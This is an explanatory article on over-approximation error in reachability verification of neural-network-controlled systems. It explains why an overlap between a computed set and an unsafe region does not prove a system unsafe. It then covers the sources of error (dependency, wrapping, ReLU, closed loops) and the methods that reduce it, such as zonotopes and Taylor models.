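# Over-approximation error in reachability verification: why an overlap with an unsafe region does not prove a system unsafe

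## What does a reachability verifier compute, and what follows from an overlap?

Reachability verification is a family of mathematical methods for checking whether a system can enter a state that its designers have forbidden, such as a car too close to the car ahead, a robot inside an obstacle, or a patient's blood sugar above a limit. A reachability verifier, the program that carries out the check, works with sets of states and so covers every permitted run at once, whereas a simulation follows a single run from a single starting state. The exact set of states that a system can enter is usually too hard to compute, so most verifiers compute a larger set that certainly contains it. If this larger set contains no forbidden states, the system cannot enter one, but if it does contain some, the computation has not settled whether the system can enter them.

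### A robot, an obstacle and a goal

A small robot supplies nearly all the parts of the problem. It comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, whose latest round Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026). Four numbers describe the robot at any moment: its coordinates x and y, its heading θ and its speed ν. Together they form its *state*. The *dynamics* are the rules by which the state changes, here four equations for rates of change:

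dx/dt = ν cos θ, dy/dt = ν sin θ, dθ/dt = u₁, dν/dt = u₂.

A neural network produces the turning command u₁ and the acceleration command u₂, each between −1 and 1. Every 0.2 seconds, it takes the robot's current position, heading and speed as input and outputs new commands. These commands change the robot's state, which becomes the network's next input. A controller and a physical system connected in this way form a *closed loop*. A verifier has to analyse the two together because each command affects the states that determine all later commands.

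The *starting set* contains every state in which the robot is at rest with heading zero and x and y both lie between 2.9 and 3.1. The *time horizon* is 6 seconds, after which the robot must be in a goal region, a square of side 1 around the origin. An obstacle fills the square where x and y lie between 1 and 2, so the *unsafe set*, U, consists of every state whose position falls in that square, at any heading and any speed. The example lacks only a *disturbance*, which is an influence that the designers can bound but not foresee. A car model in the same competition has one, an error of up to 0.0001 in either direction on the car's acceleration.

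For systems that move in discrete steps, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, pack dynamics, controller and disturbance into one line. From a state x, the next state is

x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ,

where F gives the system's own motion, u(x) is the network's output, B is the matrix through which that output acts, ε is any permitted disturbance and δ is the length of the step. Since ε can take many values, one state can have many successors, and even a single starting point soon grows into a set.

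### The exact set and the computed set

The *reachable set* at time t, written R(t), contains all states the model can be in at time t, from any permitted start and under any permitted disturbance. The model is safe if R(t) contains no state in the unsafe region U at any time up to the horizon.

Even for linear systems, which are the easier kind, R(t) can be computed exactly only in rare special cases (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, 2022). For many types of system, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system reaches a given state (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, 2021). Neural networks add another difficulty, because verifying one is NP-complete even in isolation, with no robot attached (no known algorithm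 is fast on every case). *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) gives this as its reason for using an approximation instead of the exact set.

Verifiers therefore compute an *over-approximation* R̂(t), a set that contains all of R(t) and usually more. The surplus is the *over-approximation error*. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show the basic method using a program that bounds the outputs of neural networks and of larger functions built around them. Let g be the function that takes each state of the closed loop to the next one, and let S be a box of possible current states, with one interval for each variable. The program finds lower and upper limits for every variable, which together define a box that contains g(S). That box becomes the input to the next step, and so on up to the horizon.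 For the robot, 6 seconds contain thirty rounds of commands, and because the robot moves continuously, the tool must also cover the moments between commands. Each round may add states that the robot never enters, but it must keep every state that the robot does enter.

The result can be used in a safety proof because it is guaranteed to err only by including too much. An estimate of R(t) that was too large in some places and too small in others would support no firm conclusion. An under-approximation, which errs only by leaving states out, helps in finding real dangers but cannot establish safety, because it may omit an unsafe state that the system can reach.

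A verifier is *sound* if it never reports an unsafe model as safe, and *complete* if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. A method that computes the exact set is both. A method that computes R̂ once and stops is sound but incomplete, because the surplus can prevent it from proving that a safe model is safe but can't make an unsafe model appear safe.

### What the computed set can settle

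Suppose that R̂(t) misses U at every moment up to the horizon. Since R̂(t) contains R(t), R(t) also misses U, and the model is safe up to the horizon, however large R̂(t) is. In the competition's cruise-control problem, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. The tool immrax computed two bands over the next 5 seconds, one for the distance between the cars and one for the distance that counts as safe. The bands never touch, which proves that the model is safe for those 5 seconds. *Power System CBFs* (2026), which applies the same test to models of power systems, calls such a certificate "sound and one-sided".

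If R̂(t) and U overlap, the argument just given does not apply, because a state in the overlap may belong to R(t) or to the surplus. Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues (2019) state in *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing* that the overlap does not by itself imply that the system violates its safety property.

A computed set can contain an entire unsafe region that the system cannot reach. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, x and y, and the exact reachable set is the diagonal line x = y from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The smallest box around that line is the unit square. Let the unsafe region U be the small square in its lower right corner, with x between 0.8 and 1 and y between 0 and 0.2. U lies wholly inside the box, but no state in U is reachable, because x is at least 0.8 there, y is at most 0.2, and a reachable state needs the two to be equal.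 The closest corner of U, at (0.8, 0.2), is about 0.42 away from the diagonal. Computing the box more carefully would not remove the overlap, since this is already the smallest box that contains the line.

Take a second model, whose exact reachable set is the other diagonal, x + y = 1, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Its smallest box is the same unit square. This time the stretch from (0.8, 0.2) to (1, 0) runs straight through U, and the model is unsafe. The two models give identical boxes and have identical unsafe sets, so nobody who sees only the box and U can tell which model produced them. This is the exact sense in which nothing follows from an overlap. It also rules out the tempting compromise that a large overlap is at least a bad sign: in both models the overlap is all of U. (Why boxes lose the relation between x and y, and what else makes computed sets swell, is a matter of how the arithmetic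 works.)

An overlap proves the system unsafe only when the computed set R̂(t) lies wholly inside U at some time t. R(t) is part of R̂(t), so it lies inside U too, and every run that lasts until t is in a forbidden state then. The reverse containment proves nothing, as in the diagonal example, where U lies inside the box. If U were instead the larger square from −1 to 2 in both variables, the box would lie inside U and every reachable state would be unsafe.

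The words "every run that lasts until t" do not guarantee that any run lasts that long. If none does, R(t) is empty, and the empty set lies inside every set. Althoff and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each start and disturbance together yield exactly one trajectory, defined for all time. In the discrete-step model of Akinwande and colleagues, every state has a successor, so a run can always continue. But in systems that switch between modes of operation, each with a region that the run must not leave, there may be no run that lasts until t. Bogomolov and colleagues note that the sequence of modes and sets that their analysis computes may correspond to no run.

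This way of proving a model unsafe rarely works on the whole starting set, because it needs every run to be in the unsafe region at the same moment, even though one such run is enough to make the model unsafe. It becomes practical on a very small piece of the starting set, and if it succeeds for one piece, the model is unsafe.

The same reasoning works backwards in time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes starting from U and computing the states from which the system can reach it. If an over-approximation of those states misses the starting set, the model is safe, but an overlap again leaves the question open. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses both forward over-approximations and backward ones, which cover the states that may reach a target.

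### Goals turn the logic round

Many specifications also require the system to reach a goal set. Wetzlinger and colleagues require the reachable set to lie inside every goal set and to be disjoint from every forbidden one. The goal requirement at time t can be checked by treating everything outside the goal G as the unsafe set, because R̂(t) lies inside G exactly when it does not overlap the outside of G.

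| Position of R̂(t) | The region is unsafe | The region is a goal, due at time t |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the region | No run is in it at time t | No run has arrived |
| Overlaps it, and sticks out | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |
| Lies wholly inside it | Every run is in a forbidden state | Every run has arrived |

The bottom row assumes that runs last until t. This assumption matters as much for goal regions as for unsafe regions. If a system jams before t, its reachable set at t is empty, and because the empty set is contained in every region, the system would count as having reached any goal.

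If the small corner square in the diagonal example is a goal instead of a hazard, the box overlaps it but no run reaches it, so the overlap doesn't prove arrival. The box can also fail to prove an arrival that does happen. If the goal is the band of states in which x and y differ by at most 0.1, every reachable state is in the band, but the box extends beyond it on both sides.

Timing makes goals harder to verify in practice. The car model with the small disturbance has to reach a target region within 10 seconds, and in simulations it arrives only at the last moment. A set that covers the final time interval therefore includes states in which the car has not yet arrived. To avoid this, the developers of the tool JuliaReach divided the starting set into 21 boxes and evaluated their set at exactly 10 seconds, which proved that it fits inside the target. Akinwande and colleagues require only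 that each starting state reaches the goal at some step, which can differ between starting states. Showing that the whole set is inside the goal at one step is enough to prove this. If the whole set is not inside the goal at any step, that would not disprove the property, even if the sets were exact.

### Two ways to misread the result

Failing to prove a system safe is different from proving it unsafe, though the two are often confused. Chen and Sankaranarayanan's *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* shows computed ranges for a patient's blood glucose under two versions of an automated insulin-infusion algorithm. For one version, the analysis proves that glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For the other, it cannot establish that bound. The second result shows only that the computed range went too high, and it does not identify a case in which a patient's glucose would.

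JuliaReach could not verify the obstacle-avoiding robot with its ordinary controller. CORA and CROWN-Reach verified it after splitting the starting set into smaller pieces (640 for CROWN-Reach). The modelled robot was therefore safe, and engineers who took JuliaReach's failure as evidence of a collision would have tried to repair a working controller.

Some solvers report a violation when they have found only an overlap. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, warn that a solver may return "violated" because its over-approximation leaves the permitted region, even though the property holds. Under their definitions such a solver is still sound, because soundness concerns only the answer "holds", and the false "violated" counts against its completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024)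 uses a stricter definition, which requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine as well as its proofs to be valid. The label "sound" therefore does not tell a user whether to believe a "violated" result. The user has to check whether the result comes with a *witness*, a concrete start and run that enters U, or only with an overlap.

It is also a mistake to dismiss an overlap as over-approximation error because a batch of simulations found no violation. Simulations cover only some of the possible runs, so they can miss an unsafe one. Chen and Sankaranarayanan illustrate this with a small system that switches between four modes, where only 6 of 5,000 randomly chosen runs ever entered one particular mode. They also report encountering more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations found no violation, but a more exhaustive method found one quite easily.

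## Why do interval and box bounds include states that the system never reaches?

A box stores one interval for each variable and nothing about how the variables depend on each other, so the smallest box around a diagonal line is a whole square. Most of the error in interval and box methods comes from losing these dependencies. This loss can happen within a single formula, from one time step to the next, among the neurons of a network, or between a controller and the machine it steers.

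### The rules of interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies somewhere in [a, b] and y somewhere in [c, d], then

- x + y lies in [a + c, b + d];
- x − y lies in [a − d, b − c];
- x · y lies between the smallest and the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd;
- x / y lies in the product of [a, b] and [1/d, 1/c], provided that [c, d] does not contain zero.

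*On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) gives these rules and explains how they stay valid on a computer, which stores only finitely many digits. The program rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so rounding can widen an interval but cannot cut off a true value.

To bound a longer formula, a program replaces each operation with its interval version. This gives an *inclusion function*, which takes a box of inputs and returns a box that contains every possible output. The tool immrax, which proved the cruise-control problem safe, builds inclusion functions automatically. Intervals take little computation because each needs only two numbers. However, Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025) warn in *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* that intervals are in many cases too wide to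 be useful.

Each rule is exact on its own if x and y can vary independently, because every value in the resulting interval then comes from some pair (x, y). Errors arise when x and y depend on each other.

### The dependency problem

Suppose x lies in [0, 1]. The expression x − x is always zero, but the interval subtraction rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated numbers. To get the value 1, the first x would have to be 1 while the second was 0. Rump and Kashiwagi point out in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic* that ordinary interval arithmetic never returns exactly zero for X − X unless the interval X is a single number.

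Interval arithmetic overestimates the range of x(1 − x) for x in [0, 1]. The factor 1 − x also lies in [0, 1], so the product rule gives [0, 1]. The true range is [0, 1/4], with the maximum at x = 1/2. An output of 1 would require both x and 1 − x to equal 1, which is impossible. If the specification forbids outputs above 0.5, the interval bound overlaps the unsafe set and raises a false alarm, since no output exceeds 1/4.

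This is the *dependency problem*, and its size depends on how the formula is written. Expanding x(1 − x) into x − x² gives a worse bound, [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. Completing the square gives 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², in which x occurs only once. Here x − 1/2 lies in [−1/2, 1/2], its square lies in [0, 1/4], and the result is [0, 1/4], which is exact. The program still has to treat squaring as a single operation. If it multiplies [−1/2, 1/2] by itself, it gets [−1/4, 1/4] for the square, and the upper limit of the result rises to 1/2.

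Neher and colleagues give a similar example with x/(1 + x) on [1, 2]. Evaluating it directly gives [1/3, 1], while the equivalent formula 1 − 1/(1 + x) gives the true range, [1/2, 2/3]. In general, the interval result is exact if every variable occurs only once in the formula and every operation is continuous. Few useful models have this form. Even when the formula for one time step does, the starting values appear repeatedly in the combined formula once a verifier chains several steps together.

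### The wrapping effect

Boxes can also go wrong when every interval is as tight as possible. Consider a system with two variables and the dynamics

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x.

Every state circles the origin clockwise at a constant distance and returns to its starting point after 2π units of time. Let the starting set be the square [−1, 1]². The exact reachable set at any moment is this square rotated about the origin.

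After a 45-degree turn, the square's corners lie on the two axes at distance √2 from the origin, so the smallest box around it is [−√2, √2]². That box has twice the area of the exact set, so half of it consists of states that the system does not reach. The interval for each coordinate is exact, so the error comes from the shape of the box. Neher and colleagues, discussing the same rotation, note that dependency does not cause the error.

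The damage grows because the box becomes the starting set for the next step. Its corner (√2, √2) lies at distance 2 from the origin, whereas no real run ever goes beyond √2. The verifier cannot tell this corner from a reachable state, so it turns the corner along with everything else, and the next box has to extend to 2. The computation has picked up runs that never began in the original square. Each step multiplies the half-width by √2 again:

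1, 1.41, 2, 2.83, 4, 5.66, 8, 11.3, 16.

After eight steps the exact set is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide as that set and has 256 times its area. Suppose states with x ≥ 3 are unsafe. The box overlaps them from the fourth step on, although x never exceeds 1.41 in any run.

This accumulation of error is called the *wrapping effect*. Ramon Moore, a founder of interval analysis, first observed it in 1965, according to Neher and colleagues, and the rotation is his classical example. The effect hurt the reputation of interval methods, which acquired a "stigma of exponential overestimation", as Kühn (1998) writes in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*.

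#### Why very small steps do not help

In most numerical work, smaller steps give better answers. Here they make matters worse. If the square turns by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, its corner reaches a coordinate of cos θ + sin θ, so each new box is wider than the last by that factor. Zhang (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, gives the same factor for Moore's example. With n equal steps in a full turn, θ = 2π/n, and the final half-width is

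(cos θ + sin θ)ⁿ.

| Steps in one full turn | Final half-width (exact value: 1) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 |
| 16 | 72 |
| 32 | 178 |
| 100 | 366 |
| 1,000 | 515 |
| Limit for ever smaller steps | 535 |

Four steps cause no error, since a quarter turn maps the square exactly onto itself. For very small θ, cos θ + sin θ is close to 1 + θ, so the formula is close to (1 + 2π/n)ⁿ, which tends to e^(2π), or about 535, as n grows. A smaller step adds less error, but more steps are needed, and each one enlarges the error from earlier steps.

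*Simultaneously Dissipative Operators And The Infinitesimal Moore Effect In Interval Spaces* calls this expansion the *infinitesimal Moore effect*. Where it occurs, the intervals expand however small the step, even if the program solves the equations exactly within each step. A better equation solver therefore does not eliminate the expansion if the program still puts the result back into a box after each step.

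#### Stable systems can have exploding bounds

A rotation neither grows nor shrinks, so one might hope that a system which settles down would pull its boxes in too. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, shows that it may not. The example is a digital filter, a rule that computes each output from the two previous outputs and from recent inputs:

xₙ = 1.8 xₙ₋₁ − 0.9 xₙ₋₂ + 0.047 (uₙ + uₙ₋₁ + uₙ₋₂).

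The inputs u all lie between 9.95 and 10.05. In ordinary arithmetic, with random inputs, the output settles near 14. In interval arithmetic, the output interval is about 117 wide after 10 steps and about 4·10¹⁷⁰ wide after 500.

The minus sign before 0.9 explains the difference. In the real filter, that term offsets part of the growth from the term before it. But subtracting an interval adds its width, so the widths follow a rule of their own:

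wₙ = 1.8 wₙ₋₁ + 0.9 wₙ₋₂ + a constant.

Revol compares the long-run growth factors of the two rules. Ignoring the inputs, the filter multiplies differences by about 0.95 per step, while the interval rule multiplies widths by about 2.2. For any linear rule with matrix A, the system's behaviour depends on A, while the box widths depend on |A|, which is A with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The widths settle if the growth factor of |A| is below 1. If it is above 1 but the growth factor of A is below 1, the boxes grow without limit even though the system is stable.

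### A neural network with two neurons

The networks in the robot and car examples consist of layers. Each neuron adds up its inputs with certain weights, and many networks then apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A very small network of this kind has one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Only the first neuron is active when x is positive, and only the second is active when x is negative. In both cases f(x) = |x|, so the true range of outputs on the input interval [−1, 1] is [0, 1].

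An interval program bounds the network's values layer by layer. Since x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], it bounds each of the two hidden neurons by [0, 1] and their sum by [0, 2]. Suppose the specification requires an output of at most 1.5. The network always meets this requirement, but the program raises a false alarm because its bound overlaps the forbidden outputs.

The two hidden neurons are never active together, so their values, written as a pair, always have the form (t, 0) or (0, t). These pairs trace two sides of the unit square, and the smallest box containing them is the full square. The box therefore includes the corner (1, 1), which would give the output 2 but which no input produces.

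On an input interval [−a, b] with a and b positive, the same calculation gives [0, a + b] instead of [0, max(a, b)]. If the input interval lies entirely on one side of zero, one neuron is off throughout and the bound is exact. The error arises only where the analysis can't determine whether a neuron is on or off, which happens with more neurons when input intervals are wide.

In a larger network, the weighted sums add the kind of error Revol describes. A neuron's output may depend on the difference between two nearly equal values. That difference is small in every real run, but interval arithmetic adds the widths of the two values' intervals. Someone who knew that f(x) = |x| could substitute a single absolute-value operation and get the exact answer, but nobody has such a formula for a network with thousands of trained weights.

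### Curves, time intervals and switches

*Nonlinear terms.* The robot's motion contains the term ν cos θ, where ν is its speed and θ its heading. One common technique, which Althoff and colleagues describe, replaces such a term with a simpler one and adds an interval large enough to cover the difference. Near θ = 0, a verifier can replace cos θ with 1. If θ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the difference lies in [−0.125, 0]. The simplified model then allows every value from 0.875 to 1 at every heading in that range, including θ = 0, where the cosine is exactly 1. If the range of θ doubles, the interval for the difference becomes [−0.5, 0], which is four times as wide, so this kind of error grows faster than the set itself.

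Nonlinear motion can also bend a set into a shape that a box fits badly, even if the motion is calculated without error. In an example that Zhang takes from Eijgenraam, x never changes and y grows at the rate x². The starting set is the line segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). After one unit of time, the exact set is the arc y = x², which has no area, but the smallest box around it has area 2. Any other convex shape (one without dents or holes) that encloses the arc must also include the unreachable state (0, 1), because it lies halfway between the arc's two ends. Every state on the arc differs from (0, 1) by at least about 0.62 in x or y.

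Covering the times between steps also adds error. For linear systems, Althoff and colleagues describe a method that encloses the sets at the start and end of a step in one convex shape, then enlarges that shape because runs may curve. In the rotation, a state that moves from (1, 0) through 45 degrees follows an arc that bulges up to 0.076 beyond the straight line between its ends. The enlargement has to cover this bulge, but the method extends the shape on every side, including sides that no run visits.

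This error shrinks in proportion to the step length if the program doesn't simplify the sets it computes. But the description of those sets gets longer with each step, even with shapes that fit better than boxes, so many tools simplify the set after every step to keep the computation fast. Althoff and colleagues point out that smaller steps then generally no longer reduce the error, which is the wrapping effect again.

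Some systems switch to a different mode, with different rules of motion, when they enter a region called a *guard*. For example, a thermostat turns on the heating below 18 degrees. A computed set usually crosses a guard over several time intervals, and each piece that touches the guard starts a new set in the new mode. After a few switches there may be too many sets to follow, so tools merge them into one.

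Suppose two pieces arrive in the new mode as the boxes [0, 1]² and [4, 5]². Their total area is 2, but the smallest single box around both is [0, 5]², which has area 25 and is mostly empty. Althoff and colleagues warn that merging can make the error grow very quickly. A sloping guard adds error even without merging. If states in the unit square can switch only where x + y ≥ 1.5, those states form a triangle of area 0.125, and the smallest box around it has area 0.25. Shorter time steps do not remove this error. The extra area can also touch a guard that no real run reaches, and the verifier must then follow the system into a mode it never enters.

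The computed set also grows if the model allows larger disturbances than occur in the real system. The extra states are reachable in the model, so they are not over-approximation error in the sense used here.

### How the errors compound in a closed loop

A simple controller shows what happens when a verifier passes boxes back and forth between a network and a machine. Let x be the distance of a vehicle from the centre of its lane, with negative values to the left. Every tenth of a second, the controller chooses a correction u = −x, and the new position is

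x + 0.1u.

A network with two hidden neurons can implement this controller exactly, as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). The actual new position is 0.9x, so the vehicle moves towards the centre at every step.

Suppose that x lies in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic finds the exact range of u, which is also [−1, 1]. It then computes the next position as [−1, 1] + 0.1·[−1, 1] = [−1.1, 1.1], while the true range is [−0.9, 0.9]. The result is too wide because the interval for u doesn't record which correction belongs to which position. The calculation therefore includes a vehicle at the right edge that steers further right, although the controller issues that command only at the left edge.

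After 50 steps, or five seconds, the exact half-width has fallen to 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005, while the computed half-width has risen to 1.1⁵⁰, about 117. The controller has steered the vehicle almost exactly to the centre, but the computed bounds still include positions more than a hundred lengths away.

Neher and colleagues find the same weakness in Moore's original method for differential equations, whose intervals get wider at every step. They add that more sophisticated interval methods do not have this property. In neural control, the weakness is hard to avoid entirely because many verifiers handle the dynamics and the network in turn. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* classes such verifiers as propagation methods and notes that they can handle more variables than methods that encode both parts together, but less precisely.

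The other errors make the bounds grow faster. If the network is larger and its computed output interval is twice as wide as the true one, the growth factor in the example rises from 1.1 to 1.2, and the half-width after 50 steps is about 9,100. Nonlinear terms can have a larger effect. If the growth factor is still 1.1 but enclosing a nonlinear term adds a further 0.1w² to a half-width of w, then at w = 0.1 the linear part adds 0.01 in a step and the nonlinear part adds 0.001. At w = 1 they add 0.1 each. At w = 10 the linear part adds 1 and the nonlinear part adds 10, and from there the bound grows faster than any exponential. A wider state box also leaves more neurons undecided, which widens the range of possible commands and therefore the next state box. Bounds that look reasonable for most of a run can therefore become useless within a few steps, and Neher and colleagues note that a method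 may then break down altogether.

Some loops behave differently. Suppose that the vehicle returned towards the centre even without steering, so that the next position was 0.5x + 0.1u, with u = −x as before. The exact factor per step is 0.4 and the interval factor is 0.6. Both are below 1, so both half-widths shrink to zero, and plain intervals may be good enough to prove safety. In the first version, all of the stability came from the controller's response to the vehicle's position, and boxes lose that relation between position and steering. Intervals are therefore weakest when stability depends on the controller, which is when a verifier most needs to show that the controller works.

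### Measuring the error

The simplest measure of over-approximation error is the *width ratio*, which divides the width of the computed interval for a variable by the width of its true range. It is 4 for x(1 − x), 2 for the network that computes |x|, and 16 for the rotated box after a full turn. The *volume ratio* divides the volume of the whole computed set by that of the true set, using area if there are two variables, and is 256 for the rotated box.

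Volume ratios are hard to interpret when there are many variables. If every side of a box is 10 per cent too long, the volume is 1.21 times the correct value with two variables but about 2.6 times with ten. The ratio is also undefined if the exact set has no volume, as with the parabolic arc. And a serious error can have little effect on the ratio, because a long, thin spike may reach far into an unsafe region while adding almost no volume. Kühn rejects volume for this reason and uses the *Hausdorff distance* instead.

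A sound over-approximation contains the reachable set, so the Hausdorff distance between the two is the largest distance from any state in the computed set to its nearest reachable state. For the unit square around the diagonal, it is about 0.71, the distance from the corner (1, 0) to the midpoint of the diagonal. For the rotated box after eight steps, it is about 21, the distance from (16, 16) to (1, 1).

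Suppose that the Hausdorff distance between the computed set and the reachable set is at most ε. If every reachable state is more than ε away from the unsafe set U, the computed set cannot touch U and the proof succeeds. An overlap with U therefore means that some reachable state lies within ε of U, even if the overlap is a false alarm and the system never enters U.

Usually ε is unknown, because finding it requires knowing the exact set. Zhang's algorithm is an exception because the user chooses ε in advance, and the algorithm returns a collection of boxes in which every point lies within ε of a reachable state in each coordinate. Zhang knows of no other algorithm for this kind of problem that offers such a guarantee. Without that guarantee, a computed set may be large because the error is large or because the reachable set itself is large.

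Whether an analysis is precise enough depends on where U lies, not only on the size of the error. After a full turn, the rotated box is [−16, 16]², although the true set is a square with half-width 1. This box is still enough to prove the system safe if the unsafe states are those with x ≥ 20. The much tighter box [−1.01, 1.01]² would raise a false alarm if the unsafe states began at x = 1.005.

The direction of the error also matters. The robot's unsafe set is defined only by position, so a large error in speed or heading can't cause an overlap at the same moment, but it can cause one later because speed and heading determine where the robot goes next.

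Whether the over-approximation in the two-neuron network causes a false alarm depends on the specification. The computed output interval is [0, 2], and the true range is [0, 1]. If the limit on the output is 2.5, the interval proves that the network meets it. If the limit is 1.5, the interval overlaps the forbidden outputs, but this is a false alarm because the network never outputs more than 1. If the limit is 0.9, the interval also overlaps the forbidden outputs, and the network does violate the limit, since the input x = 1 produces an output of 1.

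## Which methods reduce the error, and what do they cost?

The most direct way to reduce the error is to describe sets in a way that keeps some of the relations between variables that a box loses. A verifier can also split the starting set into smaller pieces, bound several time steps together, or work on a fixed grid of states. Developers who can still change the controller may train it so that a fast analysis gives tight bounds. All of these methods need more computation than plain intervals, and the amount often grows steeply with the number of variables, neurons or time steps.

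### Shared error terms and zonotopes

An *affine form* writes an uncertain number as a central value plus multiples of unknown *error terms*, each between −1 and 1. A number x in [0, 1] becomes 0.5 + 0.5β, where β is the error term, and every quantity a program computes from x contains the same β. In x − x the two β terms cancel and leave zero, whereas interval subtraction gave [−1, 1].

If several variables share error terms, the possible states form a *zonotope*. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, define it by a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₕ, the *generators*:

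Z = {c + β₁g₁ + … + βₕgₕ, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1}.

A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis. The smallest box around the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is the whole unit square, but a zonotope with centre (0.5, 0.5) and the single generator (0.5, 0.5) represents the diagonal exactly. Both coordinates contain the same β, so they are always equal, and the false overlap with the corner square disappears.

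When a time step multiplies every state by a matrix M, the verifier multiplies the centre and each generator by M, and the result is the exact new set. The rotating square [−1, 1]² has its centre at the origin and the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). A clockwise turn through 45 degrees changes the generators to

(0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71).

These generators describe the turned square without the corners that a box adds. After seven more turns, they return to (1, 0) and (0, 1), whereas the boxes were 16 times too wide by that point. The verifier finds the largest x in the set by adding the absolute values of the generators' first entries. This sum never exceeds 1.41, so the verifier no longer raises the false alarm at x ≥ 3.

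Nonlinear motion is harder to handle because the verifier covers each approximation error with a small box, which adds generators. The robot has four variables, so one box per round of commands adds 120 generators over thirty rounds. Tools therefore keep replacing the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. One common method encloses the surplus generators in a box, but doing this repeatedly brings back the wrapping effect. Another lengthens some of the remaining generators until they cover the ones removed.

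Which method does less damage depends on what the system does next. For a generator g and the next step's matrix M, Krsmanović and colleagues measure the cost of boxing as

‖ |M| |g| ‖₁ − ‖ Mg ‖₁,

where |M| and |g| contain the absolute values of the entries, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the next step is another 45-degree turn, boxing (1, 0) costs nothing, while boxing (0.71, 0.71) costs 1. Their program makes this comparison for each surplus generator separately. Across eleven nonlinear test scenarios, it gave tighter sets than the standard methods in almost every case and took about 10 per cent longer on average. It did worse in a few cases, which Krsmanović and colleagues put down to poor predictions of the next step.

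### Curved sets

Zonotopes are convex, so none fits the arc y = x² tightly. A *polynomial zonotope* also allows powers and products of error terms, so it can describe the arc exactly as the set of points (β, β²). *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) proposed a compact form of this representation that uses a matrix of exponents to record the power of each error term in each product. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) applies polynomial zonotopes to systems whose coefficients are also uncertain. Multiplying an uncertain coefficient by an uncertain state multiplies their error terms. A polynomial zonotope can keep that product, while a plain zonotope has to bound it with a new interval.

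"Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics" (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes a *Taylor model* as a polynomial plus an interval that covers everything the polynomial misses. For cos θ with θ between −0.5 and 0.5, the polynomial 1 − θ²/2 needs only the interval [0, 0.0027], which is over 40 times narrower than the interval needed with the constant 1.

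For a differential equation, the exact solution is unknown, so the tool has to prove that the interval is wide enough to contain the polynomial's error. It starts with a trial interval and applies one round of *Picard iteration* to the polynomial plus that interval, integrating the equation along the current approximation to obtain a new one. If the resulting error interval lies inside the trial interval, the trial interval was valid, and further rounds can narrow it. If not, the tool repeats the check with a wider interval.

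The drawback is the number of polynomial terms. A polynomial of degree up to 3 can have 35 terms with four variables, 455 with twelve and 67,525 with seventy-two, and the tool needs one polynomial for each state variable. Shen and Chou avoid this growth by keeping only linear terms and, optionally, their products with time. They applied this reduced form to six simulated quadrotors with 72 state variables in total. Over 100 time steps, the position intervals were on average 1.37 times as wide as the ranges found in 100,000 simulated runs, and the computation took 0.2 seconds. The true ratio may be lower, because simulations can miss the extremes.

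Curved sets also make the final safety check harder. Frehse notes in *Reachability of Hybrid Systems in Space-Time* (2015) that they seem less suitable than convex sets for detecting overlap with a guard or a forbidden region. A tool can enclose the curved set in a simpler shape for the check, but then some of the error returns.

### Extra directions and constraints

Some proofs need precision in only one direction. In the example of the diagonal, x − y is zero in every reachable state and at least 0.6 in every unsafe one, so showing that x − y stays below 0.6 proves safety. Frehse uses *support functions*, which give the furthest extent of a set in any chosen direction. One evaluation decides whether a convex set overlaps a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Describing the whole shape to an accuracy of ε in n dimensions takes many more evaluations, and their number grows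 in proportion to 1/εⁿ⁻¹. Reducing ε to a tenth takes about 10 times as many evaluations in two dimensions and 1,000 times as many in four.

Gould and colleagues get a similar benefit from intervals by adding auxiliary variables, such as the sum of a vehicle's position and velocity. Their program bounds the new variables along with the old ones, then uses the known relations between them to shrink all the intervals. For a line of six vehicles passing an obstacle, the boxes computed without the extra variables overlap the obstacle, but the refined boxes don't. The refined analysis took 0.03 seconds for three vehicles. For twelve it took 35 seconds, while the tool CORA took 13 seconds using zonotopes.

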